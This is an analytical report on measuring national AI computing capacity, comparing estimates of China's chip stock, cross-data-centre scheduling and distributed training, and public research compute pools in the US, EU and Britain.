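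Anyone can repeat this count of cloud regions within days. It shows whether a company could rent AI chips without sending its data abroad, and which foreign providers a country depends on. But a region with 500 chips counts the same as one with 50,000, a chip on the price list may be sold out, and the count omits clusters that companies keep for themselves. A country with five small cloud regions would therefore rank above a country with one region and the world's largest private cluster. The method measures local access well, but it cannot produce a national total comparable with China's.

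### One data centre in three national totals

Counting chips by location, ownership or use gives different national totals, even when everyone agrees on the number of chips. Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It rents 80,000 to a Chinese internet company and 20,000 to Malaysian firms.

| Country | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
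| Malaysia | 100,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| United States | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |

All three columns are correct. An electricity planner in Malaysia needs the first column. The second shows which company, and indirectly which government, could cut the customers off. The third is the most relevant for estimating how many AI models Chinese developers can train and run.

Epoch AI's cluster list and customs data assign chips to countries by location. Epoch's ownership data counts rented machines as the cloud company's, so none would be counted for the Chinese customer in the example. Epoch does not track where the owners' chips are, but considers it likely that most Chinese-owned chips are in China. China's official total is presumably also based on location, because it comes from surveys and reports on centres inside the country.

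For China, the choice makes a difference of about a million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk added up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled in, made itself or could reach over the internet:

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
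| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows cover machines inside China and total about 1.8 million. The last row covers mostly data centres in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. This row is the least certain because cloud companies don't disclose how much of their capacity Chinese customers rent. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers, none would give a figure.

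A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the computing that China's AI models need for training and everyday use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared their work only after finishing. Their agreement is probably partly luck, given how wide the ranges are, but it makes the figure less likely to be several times too high or too low. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

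### Official and outside figures for China

At about 989 trillion dense FP16 operations per second for each H100, the NDA's 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. This is roughly 50% more than the ownership data implies, but less than ChinaTalk's estimate for machines inside China:

| Estimate for about the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese owners, without smuggled chips | just over 1.0 |
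| NDA, national total | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese owners, with smuggled chips | about 1.7 |
| ChinaTalk, inside China | 1.8 |
| ChinaTalk, including remote access abroad | 2.8 |

The different number formats explain little of the gap between the first two rows. China's total is in FP16 and Epoch compares 8-bit speeds, but the main AI chips in China, like the H100, are twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Huawei's 910C is about 0.77 of an H100 in ChinaTalk's 8-bit figures and 0.79 by FP16 speed. Format matters more for the 2025 cluster list, which includes older chips with no 8-bit mode.

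Counting sparsity could matter more, because it doubles a centre's stated capacity. But centres would have to count it for more than half of the capacity in Epoch's data to close the gap, and there is no evidence of errors on that scale.

However, the ownership data includes chips that Chinese customers had received but not yet switched on, so working capacity at the end of 2025 was lower than 1 million H100-equivalents. If the official total covers only working machines, the real gap is wider than it looks.

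The most likely explanation is that the ownership figure leaves out many chips. Smuggling adds 660,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch's median estimate. Chinese chip makers other than Huawei, the largest being Alibaba's chip business, add about 200,000 more, according to ChinaTalk's figures. Adding these to the original million gives about 1.9 million, more than the official total. Even with Epoch's low estimate for smuggling, the sum is about 1.5 million.

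The official total may be too low, perhaps because it omits some smuggled chips and private clusters. Double counting and exaggerated ratings would inflate it.

The figures for mid-2026 are also reasonably consistent. MIIT's 2,185 EFLOPS for June is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch recently estimated that world compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the world total would have risen from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 32 million by June. China's share would then be about 7%, compared with 8% six months earlier. Both shares lie between the 5% in the ownership data and the 10% in the customs data.

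The outside estimates are therefore good evidence that China has not made up most of its reported AI capacity, but they are too rough to reveal an exaggeration of 20% or 30%. They also cannot be used to check what share of that capacity the NDA's platform monitors, because none of these methods shows which centres report to it.

### Why an official index put China at 33%

CAICT's 2022 index gave China 33% of the world's computing, nearly five times the 7% that its AI total for June 2026 implies. The index counted general-purpose servers as well as AI chips, so a country with many ordinary servers could score well with few of the fastest AI chips. The 2022 figure also predates most of the recent AI construction, much of which has been in the United States.

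In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres building by building for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimated China's data-centre power capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States and about 31 in the rest of the world. China therefore has about 22% of the world's data-centre power but perhaps 7–10% of the world's AI compute, because many Chinese data centres run ordinary servers and China's AI chips do less computing per watt. Power capacity is simpler to estimate than AI compute, but published estimates of it still differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

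The 33% figure and Epoch's 5% could both be accurate for what they cover, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that either China or Epoch is badly wrong. But the 33% is not a useful estimate of China's share of AI compute.

### Checking a single site from above

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, part of the city of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about one site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) started with satellite images. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the machines below can use.

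The campus has three zones with almost identical buildings. One zone has few cooling towers, which makes powerful AI chips unlikely there, so Cottier and Bye left it out. The other two zones have four finished buildings with heavy cooling, which could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. To find out which buildings were running, the analysts looked for water vapour above the towers and for coloured smears that moving fans leave in satellite images. Three of the four showed signs of operation.

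The images cannot show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That total is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

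The estimate depends partly on Chinese reporting. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page multiplies the buildings' capacity by about 76%, the reported rack-occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area. Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than the area's average. If they were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100-equivalents. The chip mix comes from the same sales data as the ownership figures, so an error in that data would affect both.

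One campus in Hohhot grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March to 81,000 in August, or about 80,000 PFLOPS in FP16, as new buildings opened. Hohhot reported more than 125,000 PFLOPS for the whole city in 2026. The campus would account for nearly two-thirds of that total if the figure dates from August, but only about 15% if it dates from the spring. Checking a declared figure therefore requires its exact date as well as a good satellite image.

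Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but its 80 EFLOPS are about 3% of the national total of 2,450 EFLOPS that the NDA reported for July. Cottier and Bye searched the main hubs broadly and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. China's 52 sites with more than 10,000 chips would have to average more than half of Horinger's August capacity to supply the whole official total for June. If few of them are that large, much of China's AI capacity must be in smaller centres, which are the hardest for outsiders to find.

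## Whether pooled machines can be used together

A national total adds up the chips in hundreds of centres, but nobody can use them all as one machine. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains that the network moves data and computing tasks, not "computing power" itself. The usefulness of a pool therefore depends on the task. Sending a whole job to another centre is fairly easy if the data can get there in time. Spreading many small, independent jobs over several centres is often easier. Joining distant centres to train one model is much harder, because the sites have to keep exchanging results.

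### How a scheduler places a job

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on its own data. The company needs 512 AI cards for ten days, has 100 terabytes of data, and wrote its program for Nvidia chips. The scheduler reads these requirements and compares them with what each centre offers (the centres and prices are invented):

| Centre | Free cards | Can run the program unchanged | Yuan per card-hour | Link to Shanghai (gigabits per second) |
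|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | 256 | Yes | 12 | 400 |
| Gansu | 1,000 | No | 6 | 100 |
| Inner Mongolia | 800 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Suzhou | 600 | Yes | 14 | 400 |

Hangzhou has too few cards and Gansu has the wrong chips, which leaves Inner Mongolia and Suzhou. Sending the 100 terabytes of data would take about 22 hours to Inner Mongolia, at 10 gigabits a second, and about 33 minutes to Suzhou, at 400. The job needs 122,880 card-hours, which would cost about 1.23 million yuan in Inner Mongolia and 1.72 million in Suzhou. Inner Mongolia is cheaper even if the company has to pay for the cards during the transfer, which would add about 114,000 yuan, but Suzhou would finish almost a day earlier.

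Network delay hardly matters for this job, but it would for others. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told the People's Daily that the scheduler should route tasks by urgency, budget and chip type. Remote surgery needs the fastest connection, while model training can wait.

Once the scheduler has chosen a centre, it reserves the cards, sends the program and data, starts the job and returns the result. According to CAICT's April 2026 report on AI computing services, the seller can then charge by the card-hour, by the finished task or by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes.

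People still do some of this work by hand. The Guiyang Daily (2026) reports that when an urgent training request appeared on the system at a data centre near Chengdu, which belongs to a regional scheduling platform, staff found machines for it. The owners also have to agree on terms. Cao Zhennan, a deputy director of China's engineering research centre for high-performance computers, told Huanqiu that differences between operators' business models may be harder to resolve than the technical problems. Zhang considers it unsettled whether one authority should do the scheduling and how the participants should share the benefits.

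Long-distance links, at least, have become much cheaper. Fang Lei of DataCanvas told the China Securities Journal that the annual price of a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing had fallen in two years from more than 1 million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000. At full speed, such a line could carry the company's 100 terabytes in just over two hours. Transfers are slower when other traffic shares the line or the storage system cannot keep up.

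### Spreading many small jobs

Inference is well suited to pooling because each user's question is a separate job, so the centres do not need to communicate with one another. Once every centre has a copy of the model, only the question and the answer have to travel. Rendering films and screening possible drugs also divide easily into independent pieces.

The network delay between distant sites takes up only part of the time an AI service has to respond. CAICT's November 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure gives typical delay limits of 50 milliseconds for text chat, 100 for a talking robot and 200 for generating images or video. According to the People's Daily, China Mobile's network in Hubei connects Wuhan to all eight national hubs with a delay of 10 milliseconds, which is at most a fifth of any of these limits.

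Small centres are more useful for running and fine-tuning models than for training large ones. CAICT estimates that a centre with about 100 PFLOPS is enough to run models, or to fine-tune those with around 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Ten small centres could therefore serve ten fine-tuning customers at once. Training a new model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes a cluster of about 10,000 cards.

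Cao told Huanqiu that users of the National Supercomputing Internet draw on about three centres each at the same time, and that this made the network worth more than the sum of its parts. But a user who sends three unrelated jobs to three centres would produce the same figure. The figure is evidence that users take advantage of having several centres to choose from, but it does not show that the centres work together on one job.

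### Training one model at several sites

In data parallelism, the usual method of training, each group of chips has a copy of the model and works on different examples. After every step, the groups exchange and average their corrections to keep the copies identical. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that without careful design, these exchanges, rather than the computing, limit the speed.

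Long distances between pooled machines make training a model across them even slower. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, produces 140 gigabytes of updates per step. Sending them once takes about 11 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. If each step also takes 10 seconds of computing, the chips sit idle more than half the time. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges add 13 days. Exchanging updates only once every 100 steps would reduce this to about three hours.

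Google DeepMind's method DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", works on this principle. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps and then sends the total change in its copy of the model. A coordinator averages the changes from all M sites:

average change = (change at site 1 + … + change at site M) ÷ M

The coordinator adjusts the shared model using the average and the direction of earlier updates, then sends the result back. The copies can drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard, Donchev and colleagues sent the model in pieces while the chips kept computing, and compressed each number to 4 bits. Using 400 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, they obtained similar quality.

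That version still made fast sites wait for slow ones. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues let the coordinator proceed with whichever sites were ready. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across the United States, at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data centre. The links between sites carried only 2–5 gigabits a second, according to Google DeepMind's summary, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Ordinary training over the same links was at least 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers concede that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning ordinary training over these distances would have arranged faster links.

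Douillard, Rush and colleagues also simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits a second and the new method needed 0.84. Compressing the exchanged data to 4 bits accounts for about a factor of four of this reduction, and exchanging data less often accounts for most of the rest. The bandwidth needed rises with model size, so a model 100 times as large, with the same time per step, would need about 84 gigabits a second. One of the lines Fang described could carry that.

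In the Google tests, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with this method performed about as well as one trained the ordinary way. It scored 68.0 versus 67.8 on text tests and 55.3 versus 56.2 on image tests. The largest commercial models are many times bigger, and these results do not show whether the method matches ordinary training at that scale.

Another experiment more closely resembles a pool of idle machines. The researchers started with four groups of chips and added up to twelve more at intervals, to imitate capacity that is free only at certain times of day. With all twelve extra groups, the new method finished in 62% of the original time and ordinary training in 80%. With four extra groups, the new method finished in 75% of the original time, while ordinary training was no faster because it lost time adding machines and exchanging updates.

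Compressing updates too far makes the model less accurate. In the Google tests, 4-bit updates raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32%. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that 5 bits per number were enough. Sending 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of updates a link could carry, while tolerating a less reliable link added only 6%. Reddy's main test used a model with only 22,000 parameters, but its result is close to Google's.

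Chinese telephone companies have focused on improving the links between sites. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometres at more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster, although the link between the sites had less than a sixteenth of the bandwidth inside them. China Mobile reached 98% with a 70-billion-parameter model in Hebei, using new 800-gigabit equipment that cut the cost per bit by 40%. CAICT does not say how many chips either run used or how long it lasted, which matters because a short test on a few machines would avoid many of the breakdowns that interrupt a long one.

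Some projects have gone beyond tests. In *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, Lei, Xu and Li (2026) describe their network as the first in production use for training across data centres. Clark (2026) reported in *ImportAI 449* that the company Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with roughly 20 participants, each using eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model performed about as well as centrally trained models with similar computing budgets, though Clark considered it a bit dated for 2026.

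Runs of this kind remain small, and the largest had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures summarised in Clark's *Import AI 439* (2026). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that such training was growing about 20-fold a year and was technically feasible at the largest scale, but that its developers were unlikely to gather enough chips for that this decade. A government pool has a different problem. The NDA's platform already monitors far more capacity than these developers have, but the machines' owners would have to release large blocks of it at the same time, for months.

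### Different chips and software

The company in the scheduling example could not use Gansu's cheap cards because its program would not run on them. This is a common problem in China. Xia Lixue, who heads the computing company Infinigence, told the China Securities Journal that Chinese centres use more than ten types of chip whose programming tools and communication methods do not match. CAICT warns that moving a model from one maker's chips to another's can require extensive rewriting.

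A program that runs on a chip may still need tuning to run well. CAICT reports that China Telecom's Guangdong branch tuned DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model for Huawei chips and raised output per card to between 2.5 and 4.3 times the earlier level. A scheduler that compares centres by rated speed alone would miss such differences.

Mixing different types of chip in one training run can also waste capacity. Suppose one site has 1,000 chips of 0.8 PFLOPS each and another has 1,000 of 0.3 PFLOPS each. If both get the same amount of work and wait for each other after every step, the faster site is idle most of the time. Together they deliver 600 of their 1,100 PFLOPS, or 55%. Giving the faster site more work would recover most of the loss, but the two types of chip must still be able to exchange updates and handle numbers in compatible ways.

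Chinese projects are trying several remedies:

- **A common software layer.** CAICT describes a framework called OGPU, which is meant to let developers write a program once and run it on different makers' chips.
- **Chips that imitate the familiar ones.** Hygon designs its AI chips to work with existing research code without major changes. It built a 1,000-card cluster with Tongji University on this basis, as Ye (2026) reported in *First 1,000-Card GPGPU Cluster at a Chinese University*.
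- **Training on mixed chips.** Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink platform uses a common communication protocol to combine different chips for training and inference, according to Huanqiu. Researchers from the laboratory also worked on *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system in which clusters with different chips train one model without waiting for each other.
- **Selling results.** Infinigence charges for tokens, so its customers do not need to know which chips produced them. The company has to do the adaptation instead.

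The third remedy is the most ambitious, and a Google experiment gives it some support. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips, the slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added artificial delays. Letting the groups proceed without waiting for each other raised the share of time spent on useful work from 84% to 100%, and test scores stayed similar. But both generations came from one company and ran the same software, so combining Huawei and Nvidia chips would be harder.

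Official plans for using different chips together are cautious. Cao told Huanqiu that the National Supercomputing Internet would first connect machines of the same design, then work on connecting different ones. MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) lists 22 technical problems for companies to solve. One task is to develop a system that manages at least five centres, and a separate one is adaptation to more than three types of chip by 2026. A project could meet the chip target and still leave out most of the types Xia counted.

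### Whether pooling raises use

One figure for the benefits of pooling comes from the National Supercomputing Internet. Huanqiu reported in August 2025, alongside the service's results for 2024, that use at its member centres had risen by an average of 40%. The article does not give the starting level or explain how the rise was measured. If use was 30% before, it would have risen to 42% if the increase is relative, or to 70% if it is in percentage points. The article also gives the service's output in core-hours, a unit for ordinary processors, so the rise may have more to do with scientific computing than with AI chips.

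The second figure is larger. The Guiyang Daily reported in July 2026 that Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of the server maker Sugon's Henan subsidiary, said use had risen from under 50% to full load. The article describes the Zhengzhou core site, but Cao was speaking of the whole network. He attributed the rise to moving work between centres and away from busy periods. The newspaper did not say when or how use was measured, and Sugon has a commercial interest in the project's success. Literal full load is unlikely, because some machines are always under repair or between jobs. Cao may have meant that customers had booked all the available capacity.

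Neither figure separates the effect of pooling from the growth in demand. Suppose chip utilisation at centres that join a platform rises from 40% to 56% in a year, while utilisation at similar centres outside it rises from 40% to 52%. Utilisation in the first group has grown by 40%, or 16 percentage points, but probably only 4 of those points are due to the platform. An operator could make this comparison by connecting centres in stages and publishing utilisation for all of them.

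Finding customers for unsold cards also does little to increase the use of cards already rented. Fang estimates that most customers rarely use more than 20% of the cards they rent. Suppose a centre has 1,000 cards, and half of them are leased and 20% busy. If a platform finds similar customers for the other half, the allocation rate doubles from 50% to 100%, but chip utilisation only rises from 10% to 20%. A scheduler that looks for unsold cards would then find none, even though the chips are idle 80% of the time.

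Operators can recover that time by letting several customers share a card or by charging them for what they use. CAICT recommends dividing GPUs into smaller parts that a centre can allocate separately. DataCanvas charges 18 yuan for its unit of computing. Fang told the China Securities Journal that some small firms with irregular demand spent about 2 million yuan a year under this pricing, when a conventional lease would have started at tens of millions. Fang is promoting this product, so the 20% estimate also helps sell it. Either method works within a single company's centres, without a national pool.

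The city of Wuxi's platform had brought together 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centres and sold 24 million yuan of computing to 17 companies, according to CAICT. At an assumed price of 10 yuan per H100-equivalent hour, that would pay for about 8% of what the machines could supply in a year. This suggests that sales through the platform used only a small part of the machines' capacity. The centres may also have sold capacity directly, so their total use could be higher.

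Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, considers scheduling important when chips are scarce but much harder than outsiders imagine. Tang told the China Securities Journal that different jobs need computing and storage at different stages, that clusters with mixed chips are especially hard to schedule, and that moving data from the south to machines in the north wastes resources. Tencent is concentrating on making better use of its own machines. It could not buy as many GPUs as it wanted in 2025, and a company short of GPUs has little idle capacity to lend to a pool.

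## Research pools in the United States, Europe and Britain

The American, European and British pools avoid most of the scheduling problems that China's platforms face, because people rather than software decide where each job runs. A researcher applies for time, reviewers read the application, and a successful team gets an account on a particular machine, usually for free. These pools are very small compared with national capacity, because they consist of machines that governments bought for research, plus some donated cloud credit.

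### What each pool joins and who pays

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the most varied of the pools. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The public part is a group of university supercomputers, while companies mostly give credit for their own services. NSF's partner page lists $20 million of credit on Microsoft's cloud, $24 million of computing on Nvidia's DGX Cloud, and a donation of one million GPU-hours (the same unit as card-hours).

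Donated computing can stop at any time. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Michael, Middelkoop and Hart, 2026), a guide for applicants, listed DGX Cloud, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud as "on pause" in January 2026, which left three of the six cloud donors active.

The pilot was due to expire that month, but NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure (GovExec, 2026). In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for NAIRR, together with a centre in Texas, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). None of this money pays for chips for researchers, because NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out buying or running the machines that do the research. NAIRR still has no law of its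 own, though MeriTalk reported that senators had reintroduced a bill to create one.

The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. It had procured 12 by April 2026, including JUPITER in Germany, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). It is setting up AI Factories around some of them. Each combines a supercomputer with data, training and technical help for companies. In July, EuroHPC JU (2026) counted 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller partner sites called "Antennas". Total investment in the supercomputers and factories is about €10 billion for 2021–2027, according to a presentation by EU Space (2026).

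Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at Cambridge, both paid for mainly by the government. On the application page, Zenith replaced an older machine called Dawn in October 2026. That page, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, is published by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, and puts the government's investment in the two clusters at more than £350 million by 2030. The science ministry, DSIT, budgets £750 million for a much larger machine and expects to open the first part in early 2028, according to its notice *Expression of Interest* (2026).

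American states have begun to build pools too. New York's Empire AI has ten members, including Columbia, Cornell and the state and city universities. UBNow (2026), a university news site, describes it as a $500 million consortium. Its first machine, Alpha, was a gift from the Simons Foundation, and its second, the $40 million Beta, came fully online in August 2026. The state and the members share the cost. Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025) reports that a 2025 budget proposal combined $90 million of state capital with $50 million from new members and $25 million from the state university system.

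### How much computing the pools have

Operators describe the size of their pools in different ways, so the table's figures are chip counts multiplied by the makers' FP16 ratings without sparsity. Each Nvidia GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU, counts as one H100.

| Pool | Main AI chips | EFLOPS (FP16) |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, federally funded machines | 1,360 H100s, 904 A100s, 1,232 older or smaller GPUs | 1.8 |
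| EuroHPC, four largest machines in use | About 24,000 GH200s, 4,480 H100s, 13,824 A100s, 11,912 AMD MI250Xs | 37 |
| AIRR | 5,448 GH200s, about 576 AMD MI355Xs | 6.8 |
| Empire AI | 192 H100s and H200s, 288 B200s | 0.9 |

The first two figures overstate what the pools can give away. Another NSF programme allocates time on some of the same American machines, and the countries that host the largest EuroHPC machines keep about half of the time on them. But the NAIRR figure leaves out donated computing, such as Microsoft's credit, which would pay for about 760 H100s for one year at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

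Zenith's chip count is an estimate from its entry in the Top500 ranking. TOP500 (2026) lists 156,672 cores, including the GPUs' compute units. Each node has 128 processor cores and eight GPUs, according to the University of Cambridge, and each GPU has 256 compute units. The total is 2,176 cores per node, which implies 72 nodes and 576 GPUs.

Official descriptions often make the machines sound faster. In a presentation, STFC, a British research council, rated Isambard-AI at more than 21 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, almost four times its FP16 speed without sparsity. Slides from ExCALIBUR (2024), a British supercomputing programme, put nearly the same set of chips at 10.4 EFLOPS. Sparsity would produce the twofold difference between these ratings.

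Claims about upgrades have the same problem. New York's Beta offers 11 times the AI training capacity of Alpha, according to UBNow, but its FP16 rating is only about 3.8 times as high. Lower-precision arithmetic, more memory and faster links between chips could explain the difference. The British government announced that its £36 million investment would increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026), but Zenith is only about 1.7 times as fast as Dawn in FP16. The sixfold figure may use a lower precision, or the Top500 entry may cover only part of the machine.

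### Portals, common rules and shared logins

NAIRR gives researchers one website for many separate systems. After the scientific review, a committee with a representative from every provider matches each project to a machine, and can change both the machine and the amount of time. The provider then sets up an account, which takes one to three weeks. The new operations centre will build a better portal, where researchers can find resources, request them and run their work. But each provider still operates its own system, and a common portal doesn't merge the machines' queues.

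EuroHPC links its machines through shared ownership and a common access policy. A researcher in Portugal can apply for time on a machine in Finland under the same rules as a researcher there. Separate host centres run the machines, and applicants choose among them. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) warns that high demand may make parts of some machines unavailable and advises applicants to pick another. A national scheduler of the kind China wants would choose the machine automatically.

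Britain has a shared login as well as common rules. UKRI's *AIRR Portal* (2025) explains that applicants can sign in to the AIRR portal with their university account, through a service called MyAccessID, and request time on either machine. The two sites still manage access and jobs separately. A successful applicant for Zenith accepts an invitation through Cambridge's own access portal and submits jobs to its scheduler.

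Empire AI is the most tightly joined of the four pools because its members share the same machines. Each institution has an allocation in "service units", which Columbia University describes as a common measure for nodes with different speeds and costs. None of the four appears to move jobs automatically from a busy site to a free one. This makes them simple to run, but free time at one site does little for users waiting at another.

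### Who may apply and who decides

NAIRR is open to researchers and teachers at eligible organisations in the United States, for work that involves AI. Users of most machines do not need to be American citizens, and companies may be eligible in some cases. Users must finish within 12 months and make their results openly available. A proposal is under three pages. At least two reviewers assess whether the project is ready and feasible, whether it needs the machine, and whether the team has justified the amount of time requested. According to Michael and colleagues, a common mistake is to write the request like an ordinary grant application, without showing the calculations behind it.

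EuroHPC has separate access routes for science and industry. Its AI for Science route is open to academic and public-sector users, and to companies in EU-funded research projects. Reviewers judge excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan, but EuroHPC awards compute time in the order applications arrive. Other companies use three industrial routes, which are free for start-ups and small firms, according to Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency. Projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours must use the largest of the three.

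Britain's pool is open to academics, companies and public bodies, but businesses must pay part of their project's cost. Free computing can cover at most 70% of the cost of a small firm's feasibility study, so a firm that receives computing worth £70,000 must spend at least £30,000 of its own money on things like staff and software. For a large company developing a product, the limit is 25%.

The British system also uses lotteries for its smallest awards. Officials sort applications into three tiers. Top-tier applications get computing time first, with a random draw if there isn't enough for all of them, and the middle tier may get what is left. New users have priority. The tiers and the draw avoid fine distinctions between applications of similar quality, which reviewers are unlikely to make reliably.

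For larger awards, the applicants review one another. The *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and required each applicant to assess up to five other proposals or be rejected automatically. The organisers assign proposals so that reviewers' scores cannot affect the ranking of their own projects. This method supplies as many reviewers as applicants, but it also lets researchers read possible rivals' unpublished plans. Projects could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, so the budget could support between 5 and 160 projects.

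Only researchers at member institutions can use Empire AI. A researcher at a small New York college outside the consortium would have to apply to NAIRR or find a partner at a member university.

### How far demand exceeds supply

All the evidence indicates that demand exceeds supply, but none of the four pools appears to publish a success rate. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs Isambard-AI, said in mid-2026 on the centre's own podcast, *Node to Node*, that the machine was "full all the time" and that all calls were very heavily oversubscribed. The machine had close to 4,000 users after a year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*.

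"Full" probably means that users' jobs occupy all the nodes, which is closer to an allocation rate than to chip utilisation. It also marks a change from the priorities in the ExCALIBUR slides, which date from before the complete machine opened. The slides put fast access ahead of total utilisation so that researchers could experiment interactively, and immediate access requires some of the machine to be idle.

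Empire AI says Alpha was running at maximum capacity within its first year, when it had 85 projects. More than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta, according to Empire AI's *Who We Are* page. NAIRR publishes only the number of users it has served, which reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. That figure does not show how many others applied, or how much of their requested time the successful teams received.

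Oversubscription is weak evidence of how much compute a country should build, because the computing time is free. Some applicants would not pay the market price for what they request, and others may ask for more than they need because they expect their requests to be cut. Researchers who expect to be rejected, however, may never apply. Pools could make demand much easier to judge by publishing the number of applications and awards for each call, along with the GPU-hours requested and granted.

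### The pools' share of national AI compute

Estimating each pool's share requires a total for the country, which none of the three governments appears to publish. Outside estimates of world capacity are the best substitute. Epoch AI's figures imply about 32 million H100-equivalents worldwide in June 2026. According to its customs data, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China. Applied to the world total, the remaining 18% is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents for all other countries.

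The American figure is simply 72% of 32 million, or about 23 million. For the EU and Britain, the table uses assumed shares of the remaining 5.8 million, between a sixth and a half for the EU and between a thirtieth and a tenth for Britain.

| Pool | H100-equivalents in the pool | In the country or region | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, federally funded machines | 1,800 | 23 million | 0.008% |
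| EuroHPC, four largest machines | 37,000 | 1–3 million (assumed) | 1–4% |
| AIRR | 6,800 | 0.2–0.6 million (assumed) | 1–3% |

The American result is the most reliable, because NAIRR's share would be below 0.1% even if donated computing and missing machines made it ten times as large. The European and British ranges could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Counting only the EU's half of the time on its machines would lower EuroHPC's share to between 0.6% and 2%. No comparable total exists for New York State, but Empire AI has about 0.004% of American compute, half as much as all the federally funded machines on NAIRR's list.

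Official shares are lacking partly because governments do not know their total national compute capacity. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compared national computing resources and found that public sources rarely give a complete inventory of private clusters, so they did not present the facilities they found as national totals. They also treated supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions separately because each gives a different kind of access.

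Records can be incomplete even for public machines. When a member of Parliament asked when the chips in Isambard-AI and Dawn were bought, the British science ministry replied that it did not hold the dates centrally, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The managers of these pools also have little use for a figure showing their share of national capacity. They need to know how many GPU-hours they can award, and a national total would not help with that.

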